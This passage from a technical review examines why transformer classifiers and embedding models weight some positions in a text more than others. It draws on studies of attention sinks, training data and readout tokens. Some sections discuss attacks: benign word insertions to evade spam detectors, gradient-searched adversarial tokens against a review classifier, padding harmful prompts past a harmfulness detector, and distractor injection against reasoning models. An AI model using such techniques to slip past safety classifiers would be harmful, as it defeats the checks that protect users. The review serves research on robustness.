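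Under boundedness assumptions like those of Wu and colleagues, the first token's share still approaches 100% as depth increases without limit if the sum of $\lambda$ over all layers is infinite. If the sum is finite, later tokens keep some share. A residual connection of constant strength therefore doesn't prevent this convergence. In the three-token example with $\lambda$ at one half, the first token's share reaches 94% after twelve layers.

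Unlike Wu and colleagues, they tested their theory on real models. They used ten pretrained decoders with 3 to 176 billion parameters, half with ALiBi and half with rotary encoding. They estimated $\lambda$ in each layer from the lengths of its vectors and predicted how much each of 256 tokens influences the prediction of the next word. They then measured influence both by the gradient, which shows how the prediction responds to a tiny change in a token's embedding, and by setting the embedding to zero. The table gives the average distance between predicted and measured profiles, as a fraction of the text's length. A value of 0.62 means that influence would have to move by 62% of that length, on average, to turn one profile into the other.

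| Weight of attention in each layer | Distance from gradient influence | Distance from zeroing influence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only ($\lambda=1$) | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Half and half ($\lambda=\tfrac12$) | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Estimated from the model | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The gradient column averages over three text collections, while the other column covers only one. The two measures of influence differ by 0.06, so the match could not have been much closer.

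In a further test, the researchers weakened or strengthened attention by 20% in six of the models. In all 24 cases, the theory correctly predicted whether the influence of the first or last 26 tokens would rise or fall, although four of the changes were too small to distinguish from zero.

This is the best evidence that structure shapes influence in real decoders, but it weakens the case for a special advantage at the start. A U-shaped profile gives more influence to words at both ends, and a decoder test covered later found that end insertions were more effective than start insertions. The theory is not purely structural, because $\lambda$ comes from trained models, as do the attention patterns for the models with rotary encoding. But for the ALiBi models, the researchers removed all content from the attention calculation, keeping only the mask and the distance penalties, and the predictions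 still fitted well. All these tests concern next-word prediction, and training a decoder as a spam detector may change the profile.

Measurements of whole-text vectors do not show an advantage for the start either. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* (Yu, Han and Park, 2026) compared each document's vector with the vectors of its ten equal parts, using models not yet trained for document search. GPT-2-medium represented all ten parts about equally well. Three other decoders represented the final part best and the other nine about equally. In Qwen3-0.6B, removing the last third of a document changed its vector by 0.102 on the paper's scale, while removing the first third changed it by 0.014.

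### Attention sinks

Many decoders give much of their attention to the first token even when it means very little, a pattern known as an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used models. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B goes to the first token in a typical prompt.

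These figures support the structural view less strongly than they seem to, because the first token is usually not a word. Many models begin every text with a special marker, and words inserted at the start of the message come after it. Like a [CLS] token at the front of a decoder, the marker has the same vector for every message, so it can contain no evidence about spam. If a model uses no marker, the first inserted word takes the sink's position.

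The mask also isn't the only cause of sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) trained the same small network in two ways. When the network had to make a prediction at every position, 31.6% of its attention went to the first token. When it only had to answer a question at the end, 4.9% did, and it recalled information just as well. A classifier trained from scratch to give one verdict per message resembles the second case, so it may have only a weak sink. The paper also found that recall varied by more than 20 percentage points with the position of the answer, but this variation did not follow the size of the sink. Recall was best for answers near the start in texts no longer than those used in training, and for answers near the end in longer texts.

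### Attention is not the same as influence

Because attention multiplies each token's value vector by its attention weight, a token with a short value vector can receive a lot of attention and still add very little to the output. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that value vectors at the attention sink are typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head.

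Suppose the sink receives 80% of the attention and the other tokens' value vectors have length 1. If the sink's value vector has length 0.1, the sink contributes 0.08, while the other tokens together contribute up to 0.2. If its length is one third, the sink contributes about 0.27, which is more than the other tokens combined. So a short value vector reduces the sink's effect but does not always cancel it.

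Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they let a head do almost nothing when it has no useful information to add, which keeps the vectors of different tokens from blending. They changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through Gemma 7B, a decoder from Google. The effect spread much further when they removed the marker at the start. If this carries over to added words, a sink should make a classifier less sensitive to them. But removing the marker also gives the model an unusual input, which may account for some of the difference. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites a dissenting view that the sink carries information about the input as a whole.

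The same gap between attention and influence exists in BERT. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) analysed 992 Wikipedia passages and found that [CLS], the separator token [SEP], commas and full stops received large attention weights but contributed little. For [SEP], the correlation between attention weight and the length of the transformed vector was −0.69, so higher weights tended to go with shorter vectors.

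Kobayashi and colleagues also found that common words had shorter vectors than rare ones. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with its vector length but almost no relation to its attention weight. Common words inserted into a message may therefore contribute less than their attention weights suggest. However, the study examined BERT before any training as a classifier, and such training could lengthen the vectors of words that help separate spam from ordinary mail.

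The shares in the three-token example and in Wu and colleagues' theorem measure only how attention passes content along. Herasimchyk and colleagues' comparisons with measured influence are therefore more informative.

### Encoders have no causal mask

The main objection to the structural view is that it does not cover encoders such as BERT. Without a causal mask, every token is a centre node, so the argument for the first token fails. Wu and colleagues found this difference in two-layer networks trained on data where the answer was always in the first or last position. With a causal mask and no positional encoding, the networks learned to favour only the first position. With sine-wave or rotary encodings, they learned to favour both ends, with or without a mask.

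Yet encoders often favour the start of a text. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document, tried them in every order, and measured how well the document's vector represented each article. Both encoders they tested represented an article best when it came first. The next section covers experiments that showed a similar preference under several positional encodings.

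One remaining structural cause is that the classifier reads its result from a fixed position, the [CLS] token at the start of the text. In *LMK > CLS*, Doshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) argue that in an encoder with rotary encoding, attention from [CLS] weakens with distance, which favours the earliest words. They found this pattern in mmBERT, a multilingual encoder, on documents of more than 8,192 tokens. Training on longer texts reduced the pattern but did not remove it. Because the weakening is gradual, this explanation suits long documents better than short messages.

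The results of Schuhmacher and colleagues support this view only in part. One of their encoders represents a text by its first token, which gave the opening 128 tokens more attention than any later block. When the researchers spread that attention evenly without retraining the model, later articles were better represented, so attention was at least part of the cause. But attention and representation did not match completely. Their other encoder also favoured the first article, and because it averages over all tokens, the position of a readout token cannot explain that result.

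BERT's learned absolute encodings have no built-in preference for nearby words, but training can create one. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, learned position vectors that help nearby tokens attend to each other. In a model that classifies from the [CLS] token at the start of the input, this preference would favour early words.

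Yu and colleagues tested whether BERT's position vectors matter. They trained one BERT model for document search on texts with the relevant passage at the start and another on texts with it at the end. They measured search quality on a scale from 0 to 1 for six groups of test texts, ordered by how far into the text the answer came. Quality fell by about 0.030 per group after training on early passages and rose by about 0.048 after training on late ones. When they set all position vectors to zero and repeated the training, both trends shrank to 0.001 or less, although the models could still search. BERT therefore needed its position vectors to favour either end, and the training texts determined which end.

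## The view that training data teach models to rely on the start

BERT can learn to favour either end of a text, so something in ordinary training must lead so many transformers to favour the start. According to the training view, models learn to rely on the start from texts with informative openings, and they still rely on it when a sender fills the start of a message with harmless words.

### How training could produce the habit

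Writers tend to put the main point first, and news reports do so by convention. Training data built by Yu and colleagues give a rough idea of how strong this tendency is. For each article in a large set from Wikipedia, they had a language model write three questions, one each about the beginning, middle and end. They kept only the questions that three other models clearly matched to the intended third of the article. Of the 481,236 questions kept, 70% were about the beginning. The checking models may themselves favour openings, so the true imbalance could be smaller.

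Text length could have a similar effect. Models process training texts in a window of fixed size, so short texts leave the later positions to be filled with padding, and long texts lose whatever does not fit. If the window holds 512 tokens and four texts have 100, 200, 400 and 800 tokens, all four have a token at position 50, two have one at position 300 and only one has one at position 500. In a model with learned absolute encodings, the vectors for late positions therefore get little training. *A Frustratingly Easy Improvement for Position Embeddings via Random Padding* (2023) describes this problem in models that find answers in a passage. Its remedy is to move a random share of the padding from the end of each training text to the front, which pushes the real tokens into later positions.

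In this example, the imbalance comes from the short texts, because the truncated text fills every position. Lee and colleagues attribute the imbalance to truncation, but its effect here is to remove the last 288 tokens of the longest text, so the model learns from the openings of long texts and never from their endings.

The third possible cause is specific to models that learn from pairs of texts. An embedding model turns a text into a single vector so that a search engine can compare it with others. It usually learns by contrastive training, in which each text $a_i$ has a matching partner $b_i$, such as a question that it answers. The loss is low when the text's vector is more similar to its partner's than to those of the other texts in the batch:

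$$\mathcal L_i=-\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(a_i,b_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\text{sim}(a_i,b_j)/\tau)}$$

Here $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose the batch contains 256 pairs and $\tau$ is 0.05, the settings that Yu and colleagues used. If the opening of a text alone gives a similarity of 0.8 with the right partner and 0.4 with each of the others, the loss is about 0.08, compared with 5.5 for a random guess. Using the rest of the text can then reduce the loss only slightly. So if the partners are mostly summaries of openings or questions about them, the model can do well in training while neglecting everything else.

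### Placeholder text at the start, middle and end

Lee and colleagues ran the clearest insertion test on embedding models. They took 200 texts from each of five collections: medical abstracts, Paul Graham's essays, Amazon reviews, formal arguments and Reddit posts. They added Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless placeholder text, at the start, middle or end of each text. The added text was 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the original's length, giving 15 conditions.

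They then compared the vectors of the original and altered texts by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that both vectors point the same way, so lower values mean that the insertion changed the model's representation of the text more. The table gives the averages for filler equal to 20% of the text.

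| Positional encoding | Models | Start insertion | End insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | BGE-m3, E5-Large-V2 | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| Rotary | Nomic-Embed-Text-v1.5, E5-RoPE-base | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| Linear distance bias | Jina-Embeddings-v2-Base, Mosaic-BERT-Base | 0.981 | 0.999 |

Filler at the start changed the vector more than filler at the end under all three encodings. In the rotary models, filler at the start turned the vector by about 35 degrees and filler at the end by about 15. Filler had almost no effect on the models with linear distance bias, but they treated the two positions no more equally than the rotary models did. Their similarity fell by 0.019 for filler at the start and 0.001 for filler at the end, a ratio of about 19 to 1 (very rough, because of rounding), compared with about 6 to 1 for the rotary models.

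The table can't isolate the effect of the encoding, because it includes only two models per encoding and the models were trained differently. The figures for filler at the end may also be too high, because the researchers truncated texts that exceeded a model's length limit, which could remove the filler before the model processed it.

The paper contains several inconsistencies. It gives the number of models as eight in one place and five in another, but its description of the set-up lists seven. Its headline results are for 20% insertions, although 20% is not one of the planned insertion sizes. It also reports that start insertions reduced similarity by up to 12.3% more than end insertions, but its averages for the rotary models differ by 15.4%. The direction of the effect was the same at every insertion size, so these inconsistencies cast more doubt on the exact numbers than on the finding.

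Deleting text gave a similar result. Median similarity was 10.6% lower after removing the first half of a text's sentences than after removing the last half. When the removed half came from the middle, median similarity was still 95%.

### What shuffling the sentences rules out

An insertion at the start also shifts every original word to a later position, so the filler test mixes two effects. Lee and colleagues' second method avoids this by keeping the text at its original length. They computed a vector for each sentence on its own, then used linear regression to find the weighted sum of these vectors closest to the vector of the whole text. They used each sentence's weight as a measure of its importance. If a two-sentence text gets weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the first sentence counts for a third more than the second.

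On average, the weighted sums explained 87.6% of the variation in the whole-text vectors, and the weights fell from the start of a text towards its end. Because the first sentences could have had higher weights by being the most informative, the researchers shuffled the sentences of every text and repeated the regression. The sentence that came first after shuffling still tended to get a higher weight.

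The correlation between position and weight in the shuffled texts was −0.128 for absolute encodings, −0.116 for rotary and −0.076 for linear distance bias. All three are far too consistent to be chance, but they are small. Even with absolute encodings, position accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the weights. The correlation was stronger in texts of 5 to 15 sentences, at about −0.20 for absolute and rotary encodings, and almost absent in texts of more than 45 sentences. Short texts are more relevant to spam and abuse detection.

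Lee and colleagues conclude that the preference comes from the models' internal mechanisms and not from the structure of the texts. That is true of the texts they tested, but a model trained on texts with informative openings would still rely on the start of a shuffled text, because reordering a test text doesn't change the model's weights. Shuffling the test texts therefore can't show whether the preference is built into the model's structure or learned in training. The researchers favor truncation as the explanation, but it remains a hypothesis because they didn't train models with and without it.

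Schuhmacher and colleagues found that, in their documents made of several Wikipedia articles, the first article had a markedly smaller advantage in English and Chinese than in German, Italian, Korean or Hindi. In documents that mixed languages, English articles were well represented even in late positions. The architecture is the same for every language, so these differences probably come from what the models learned.

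### When the preference appears

*Dwell in the Beginning* (Coelho, Martins and colleagues, 2024) examines when in training embedding models begin to favour the start of a text. These models usually begin as ordinary language models, then undergo contrastive pretraining on many loosely matched texts, and are finally trained on search questions. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (Wu and Albreiki, 2025) reports that Coelho and colleagues found that language-model pretraining did not cause the preference, which emerged after contrastive pretraining. Training on MS MARCO, a collection of search questions whose relevant passages mostly come early in the document, then strengthened it.

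This timing favours the explanation based on pairs. Language models also learn from texts that open with the main point, but they must use every part of a text to predict missing or following words. Contrastive training requires only a vector that matches the right partner, and the opening may be enough to produce one.

It also matters for detectors, because developers often make a BERT classifier by training the language model directly on labelled messages, with no contrastive stage first. If Coelho and colleagues are right, pretraining would not give such a classifier a strong bias towards the start, and any bias would have to come mostly from the labelled messages.

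### Changing the training data

Yu and colleagues tested the training view directly by controlling where the useful information appeared in the training documents. Their study, which included the BERT experiment described earlier, covered eight pretrained models, four encoders and four decoders, with several kinds of positional encoding. They trained each model for document search in four ways, using questions about the beginnings of documents, the middles, the ends, or all three equally. Each training set had about 40,900 examples and the same mix of document lengths.

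Each of the eight models became best at finding information in the part of the document that its training emphasised. The table shows the search quality of Qwen3-0.6B, on a scale from 0 to 1, for questions whose answers start in the first 100 characters of a passage or after the first 500.

| Training questions | Answer in the first 100 characters | Answer after the first 500 |
|---|---|---|
| About beginnings | 0.672 | 0.407 |
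| About ends | 0.415 | 0.702 |

Balanced training removed most of the difference between positions. Yu and colleagues measured that difference as one minus the ratio of the worst position's score to the best position's. For GPT-2-medium, it was 0.592 after training on beginnings and 0.080 after balanced training. Balanced training also gave the best average search quality for five of the eight models and came within 0.007 of the best for the other three.

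Further tests make it unlikely that the models had learned something other than position. After training on beginnings, the search quality of ModernBERT, a recent encoder, changed by up to 37.7 points on a 100-point scale when the researchers moved the same passage within a document. After balanced training, it changed by less than one point. The direction of ModernBERT's preference stayed the same whether its readout was the first token, the last token, an average or a maximum. Qwen3, trained only on English questions, showed the same preferences in six other languages, so the wording of the questions can't be the cause.

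After GPT-2-medium was trained on documents with the relevant passage at the beginning, the similarity between a question and a document was still highest when that passage was at the very end. The model's search rankings, however, did follow its training.

The experiment shows that training data can determine which part of a text a model favours. It does not show that ordinary training data cause existing models to favour the start, because its questions were synthetic and far more lopsided than those in most real collections. The findings of Coelho and colleagues supply some of the missing evidence, as does another result from Yu and colleagues, who tested their models on standard search benchmarks. On FEVER, where the evidence is mostly near the beginning, models trained on beginnings averaged 0.491, while those given balanced training averaged 0.357. A developer who chooses models by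 such benchmarks would tend to keep those that favour the start.

### Captions that start with a summary

Models that match images with text are a more natural example. CLIP, a widely used model from OpenAI, was originally trained on images paired with captions, most of them a single sentence, so later developers extended it by training it on longer ones. Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) point out in *CLIP Is Shortsighted* that long captions, written by people or language models, usually open with a one-sentence summary and then add details. In Long-CLIP, a version trained on such captions, the summary alone matched the right image slightly better than the full caption did (average similarity 0.320 against 0.308).

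Swapping the first and fourth sentences of a caption lowered Long-CLIP's accuracy at finding the right image by 9.7 percentage points. Lavoie and colleagues then trained with two versions of each caption: the full text, and a version that left out the summary and put padding before randomly chosen later sentences. After this training, the same swap lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. Because the swap also moves the most informative sentence, part of the improvement may come from the model relying less on summaries wherever they appear, rather than less on the start of the text.

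Leaving out the summary raised accuracy on the same test collection from 75.2% to 80.9%. Adding padding, which gives late positions more training, lowered it from 80.8% to 79.7%, though it helped on three other collections. For long captions, the summaries seem to have been a bigger problem than undertrained positions. However, these figures measure overall accuracy, and Lavoie and colleagues do not report how much each change reduced the preference for early words.

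Changing the architecture helped much less than training on altered captions. TULIP, a CLIP model with rotary encoding, lost 7.3 points when the sentences changed places, compared with 8.7 for a Long-CLIP model of the same size and 2.0 for the one trained on altered captions. Replacing Long-CLIP's single readout token with an average over all tokens did not reduce the loss, which was 11.0 points with the average and 10.4 without it.

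Lavoie and colleagues also ran a test that closely resembles a benign insertion, putting one to five copies of the neutral sentence "This is a photo." in front of two-sentence captions. Accuracy fell in all four models they tried, even though the captions stayed well within the length limit. It fell much more in the two SigLIP models from Google, which have no causal mask in their text encoders, than in the two CLIP models, which do. If the mask were the main reason for relying on early words, the CLIP models would be more likely to show the larger drop. But the two groups also differ in training data and loss function, and the researchers did not put the same sentences at the end for comparison.

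Wu and Albreiki tried a simpler change to the data. They trained a version of Long-CLIP on captions with shuffled sentences, so that the summary could appear anywhere. To measure the effect of position, they kept one sixth of a caption, replaced the rest with padding and moved the piece they had kept through six positions. Moving the opening piece from the first position to the last cut the share of correct matches from 0.581 to 0.278 in the ordinary model and from 0.581 to 0.382 in the model trained on shuffled captions. Shuffling therefore removed about a third of the drop.

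The remaining two thirds suggest that summaries at the start do not explain everything. Some of the preference may come from CLIP's original training on short captions, which left most later positions empty. Shuffling long captions afterwards would not undo that. The model's structure may also contribute. In the same test, TULIP's share of correct matches fell from 0.66 to 0.065 when the opening piece moved two positions, while Long-CLIP's fell from 0.582 to 0.485. Wu and Albreiki conclude that rotary encoding makes the preference stronger. However, the sentence swap by Lavoie and colleagues gave no sign of this, and TULIP was larger than the Long-CLIP version it was compared with, so the role of the encoding is still unclear.

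The results for images fit the training view less well. CLIP's image encoders matched a piece of an image best when it was at the beginning or end of the sequence, which corresponds to the top or bottom of the picture. A model that had simply learned to favour informative positions should have favoured the middle, because the centre of a photograph is usually its most informative part.

### Models that read the question and the text together

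Some models trained on text rely on the start more than others. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) grouped 92,749 questions by where the answer starts in a short passage and measured how well different systems found the right passage. It did the same with longer web texts divided into thirds. The table gives search quality on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | Type | Short passages: answer in the first 100 characters | Answer after the first 500 | Longer texts: answer in the first third | Answer in the last third |
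|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Word matching | 76.6 | 79.5 | 89.6 | 88.8 |
| text-embedding-3-large | Embedding model | 85.2 | 71.1 | 86.1 | 82.1 |
| bge-m3 | Embedding model | 84.5 | 74.6 | 88.6 | 80.4 |
| NV-embed-v2 | Embedding model | 93.0 | 90.7 | 87.4 | 88.1 |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | Reranker | 93.5 | 94.5 | 95.2 | 94.7 |

BM25 scores passages by the words they share with the question and ignores order, much like early spam filters, so its stable results are expected. The reranker results are more interesting because rerankers are transformers. An embedding model has to compress a passage into one vector before the question is available, and details from later sentences can be lost. A reranker processes the question and the passage together and gives the pair a single relevance score, so it can use the answer wherever it appears. Results for all three rerankers in the study barely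 changed with the answer's position, although Zeng and colleagues tested them on smaller samples to save computing time.

A text classifier resembles a reranker in that training teaches it to look in the text for the answer to a question, though the classifier's question ("is this spam?") never changes. This suggests that a detector could be much less sensitive to position than the embedding models that Lee and colleagues tested. But the reranker's design does not guarantee this. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-ranking* (2021), which found that rerankers also favoured early text when the answers in their training data mostly appeared early.

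Results from image classifiers also support this view. Wu and Albreiki moved pieces of images to different positions and tested two ordinary classifiers, one of them a transformer, and CLIP models with the same two designs. The preference for certain positions was much weaker in the ordinary transformer than in its CLIP counterpart, and the other ordinary classifier showed no clear preference.

### From a moved vector to a changed verdict

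Even if a classifier does favour the start of a message, cosine similarity can't be used to predict whether an insertion will get the message classified as harmless. It measures how much a vector's direction has changed, but the verdict depends on whether the change was towards the harmless side.

Suppose a classifier uses the logit $w\cdot r+b$ from earlier, with a readout $r$ of length 1, weights $w$ of length 5 and $b=-1$. If the angle between $w$ and $r$ is 60 degrees, the logit is $5\times0.5-1=1.5$ and the spam score is 0.82. We can then apply the average similarities Lee and colleagues found for absolute encodings, assuming the length of $r$ stays the same.

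| Insertion | Similarity to the original vector | Turn | Lowest possible spam score | Highest possible spam score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.885 | 27.7° | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| End | 0.963 | 15.6° | 0.56 | 0.93 |

In this example, only the start insertion can turn the vector far enough to change the verdict, but the same similarity could also occur with a higher spam score or with a score that stays at 0.82. The outcome depends on what the classifier has learned about the inserted words, and Lorem Ipsum is unlikely to be typical of legitimate mail.

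The training view predicts that a classifier will be more vulnerable to harmless words at the start of a message if the telling words in its training spam mostly appear there. Researchers could test this on detectors by changing where those words appear in the training messages. Moving them to the end should move the vulnerability there too, and spreading them evenly should largely remove it. Yu and colleagues ran this kind of experiment for document search, which ranks documents instead of classifying messages.

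## The view that words near the readout token have most influence

The fourth explanation for position bias is that words have more influence when they are near the readout token, whose vector the classifier uses to reach its verdict. A word at or near that token may change the vector strongly, while a distant word's effect must pass through attention and can weaken. On this view, harmless words should affect the verdict most at the end of a message in a decoder that reads from its last token, and at the start in BERT, which reads from its first.

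### What makes the end of a decoder's text special

Every token in a decoder can pass information to the last one in a single attention step, so words near the end don't have a shorter route than words at the start. Words near the end could still have more influence for two other reasons.

The first is the residual connection, which carries a token's own vector from layer to layer. If the example message ends with "lunch was lovely" and the model adds no end marker, "lovely" is the readout token, and its content reaches the verdict without passing through attention. The table gives the three added words' share of the last token's vector. It repeats the earlier calculation, in which every token spreads its attention equally, and then adds residual connections that give attention half the weight in each layer.

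| Insertion | Attention only, two layers | With residual connections, two layers | With residual connections, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 57% | 27% | 41% |
| Middle | 21% | 18% | 18% |
| End | 4% | 39% | 24% |

With two layers, residual connections change the end of the text from the least influential position to the most influential. With a third layer, the start again has more influence than the end, because the part of its own vector that the last token keeps unchanged halves with each layer. In a deep model, the end stays more influential only if attention has a small weight in each layer or favours nearby tokens.

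The second possible reason is that some decoders favour nearby tokens. *Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) measured attention in Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B. Within a window of 16 tokens, each token attended most to itself and its closest neighbours. The window was too short to show how this compares with attention to the start of the text. *Causal2Vec* (2025) cites two earlier studies in which the vector of a decoder's end marker depended heavily on the last tokens before it.

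*Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) gives an upper limit on each token's influence. A small change to an input token can change the last token's vector by at most a constant times the input token's share, which comes from a matrix that combines attention and residual connections across all layers. The limit holds wherever the shares are largest, so it doesn't by itself favour the start or the end.

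### Ten tokens in three positions

He and colleagues tested how the position of added tokens affects a decoder classifier. They trained the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, using the last token as the readout. They then used a gradient search to choose ten tokens to add to each of 100 reviews, either at the start, 90% of the way through or at the end. The search settings were the same for each position. The table shows the attack success rates with and without the defence they developed.

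| Position of the ten tokens | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 90% of the way through | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| End | 0.97 | 0.26 |

With 100 reviews, each rate has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain their order in the undefended model. The 90% point is much closer to the end than to the middle, with only 30 tokens after it in a 300-token review. The success rate rose by 32 points over the first nine tenths of the text and by 39 points over the last tenth. This steep rise near the end fits the idea that the readout token and its neighbours have a special role, but the study did not test a true middle position.

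He and colleagues explain the order by the readout. Tokens placed earlier in the text can affect the last token only through attention, which in their view makes them less effective. But this is also true of nine of the ten tokens in an end insertion. Their first theorem deals with such tokens, and asks what happens if a defence repairs the last token's vector but leaves its neighbours disturbed. In the next layer, the change in the last token's attention output is at least

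$$\Big\|\sum_{t}\alpha_{T,t}\,W_V\Delta_t\Big\|-\mathcal E_{\text{attn}}-\mathcal E_T$$

Here $T$ is the last token, and the sum covers the other disturbed tokens. $\Delta_t$ is the disturbance to the vector of token $t$, $\alpha_{T,t}$ is the attention weight from the last token to token $t$, and $W_V$ is the matrix that turns vectors into values. The two subtracted terms account for shifts in the attention weights and any error left in the repaired token.

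Suppose nine disturbed neighbours each get 3% of the last token's attention, and each neighbour's value vector moves by one unit in the same direction. If the attention weights hardly change, the last token's attention output shifts by about 0.27 units, so the disturbance reaches the last token even after a perfect repair. If the value vectors move in different directions, the shifts can cancel out, and the theorem no longer gives a guarantee.

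The formula includes attention weights but not distance from the readout token. A token at the start of the message that gets 3% of the attention affects the readout as much as an equally disturbed token beside the readout that also gets 3%. The theorem therefore shows how nearby tokens can affect the readout, but not that they affect it more than distant ones.

The defence trains a small correction to the vectors of the final tokens, so that the classifier keeps the right verdict when those vectors are disturbed. Correcting only the last token left the success rate of end insertions at 61%, while correcting the last 20 tokens reduced it to 26%. The leakage described by the theorem would produce this pattern. Corrections were much less effective in a late layer than in an early or middle one, probably because the disturbance had already spread.

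The defence also removed most of the differences between positions, and the rest could be due to chance. This suggests that much of the advantage of end insertions came through the vectors near the readout. However, the researchers trained the defence on disturbances to those same vectors, so it would probably have helped most against end insertions whatever the cause of their advantage. He and colleagues expected it to weaken start insertions as well, but the success rate of start insertions fell by only two reviews in 100.

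### Searched tokens and ordinary words

These ten tokens were very different from a benign insertion. The search chose them for each review because they pushed the classifier towards the wrong label, and they need not resemble ordinary language. Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced the search method in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues ran it separately on each text they attacked, which they think makes it "a very strong attack".

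The search may also work better near the readout. Howe and colleagues found that success rates rise smoothly with the computing power used for an attack. The search ran for ten rounds at every position, so a longer search might raise the success rate of 0.26 at the start. The figures compare what the search found at each position, and inserting the same ten words at every position could rank the positions differently.

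Random tokens give some idea of how much the choice of tokens matters. The random attack mentioned earlier changed the verdict on 73% of the reviews within 500 attempts per text. If all reviews were equally vulnerable, a single random set of tokens would work only about 0.26% of the time. The true average could be much higher, since some reviews are easier to flip than others.

Harmless text at the end of a message can have only a modest effect even on a detector that reads from the last token, so being close to the readout doesn't guarantee a large effect. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested one such detector, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, by adding harmless text after harmful prompts. Its F1, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 86.3 to 85.0 with 50 added tokens and to 81.5 with 200. The experiment did not include insertions at the start, so it can't show which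 position was more effective.

The comparison by He and colleagues also covers only one model and one dataset. End insertions succeeded about as often against their film review classifiers based on Llama-3.1-8B (0.97) and Qwen-2.5-3B (0.99), but the researchers did not try other positions on those models.

### One decoder with two readouts

A stronger test of the view would change the readout and keep the model the same. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, came close to this while developing a measure of how much two collections of texts differ. They first represented each text by the vector of its last token in GPT-2-large. Two collections of 5,000 unaltered texts had a distance of 0.97. They then altered ten tokens in each text of one collection and measured the distance again.

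| Position of the altered tokens | Random replacements | Same tokens in shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.55 | 3.50 |
| Middle | 3.75 | 2.65 |
| End | 23.92 | 23.56 |

With the baseline of 0.97 subtracted, replacing tokens at the end had 14.5 times the effect of replacing them at the start. Displacement can't explain the difference, because replacing or shuffling tokens doesn't lengthen a text. Changes in the middle didn't consistently have more effect than changes at the start, which suggests that the effect is concentrated near the end and does not grow steadily with nearness to the readout token.

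In another test, Kornhardt and colleagues represented each text by the vectors of all its tokens. They shuffled a fifth of the tokens in either the first or the last 5% of each text. The distance between the collections rose from 0.224 to 0.340 after shuffling at the start, but only to 0.226 after shuffling at the end. Two other decoders, OLMo-2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, showed the same pattern.

The causal mask can explain the reversal, because an early change affects many more of the vectors that this second readout uses. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) makes the related point that averages in decoders combine token vectors that each depend only on the text up to their own position. So the structural view and the readout view may both be right about decoders, and the readout may determine which effect is stronger.

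This is the best evidence for the readout view, because the preferred position changed while the model's weights and mask stayed the same. The two tests used different edits, so only the direction of the effects is comparable. More importantly, GPT-2-large was not trained as a classifier. Its last vector is used to predict the next word, which often depends on the few words just before it. Training the model to detect spam could make that vector combine evidence from the whole message.

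### Models that write out their answer

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, also found that inserted text was most effective at the end of the prompt. They tested six language models that write out their reasoning before answering, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They inserted an unrelated task, such as a maths problem, into each prompt, with instructions that conflicted with the original task. Accuracy fell by an average of 48.7% with the distractor at the start, 52.5% in the middle and 60.4% at the end. The only exception was a bracket-matching distractor, which did slightly more damage in the middle than at the end.

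A decoder chooses each word of its answer much as a classifier computes its score, by applying weights and a softmax to the last token's vector. If a model answered only "spam" or "not spam", generating the answer would be very similar to classifying the message.

Reasoning models, however, write a long text between the prompt and the answer. In JudgeLM, the task in the study closest to classification, a model decides which of two responses is better. Even without a distractor, the six models averaged between 417 and 2,798 tokens per example. A distractor at the end of the prompt is therefore hundreds of tokens away from the readout token, though still nearer than one at the start.

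Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models give too much weight to the last instructions in their input. Harmless words added to spam contain no instructions, so this explanation would not apply to them. The study therefore only weakly supports the readout view of classifiers.

### Where the view runs into trouble

BERT's readout token, [CLS], is at the start of the input, so the view predicts that words near the start have the most influence. Tang and Li's finding that start insertions worked best on BERT fits this prediction, although their models never received the ends of longer emails. However, BERT's full attention gives every token a direct path to [CLS] in every layer, so the first word after [CLS] has an advantage over the last only if the positional encoding or training makes [CLS] attend more to nearby words.

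Words near the readout token have the most influence in the first-token encoder studied by Schuhmacher and colleagues, although attention explained only part of its position bias. Yu and colleagues' experiments are harder to reconcile with the view, because changing ModernBERT's readout did not reverse the preference the model had learned in training.

CLIP's text encoder is a counterexample among models with a causal mask, because it favours early text even though it takes its output from the final token. Lavoie and colleagues found that in Long-CLIP, the version trained on long captions, the final token's attention peaks on early tokens and declines steadily after about the tenth position.

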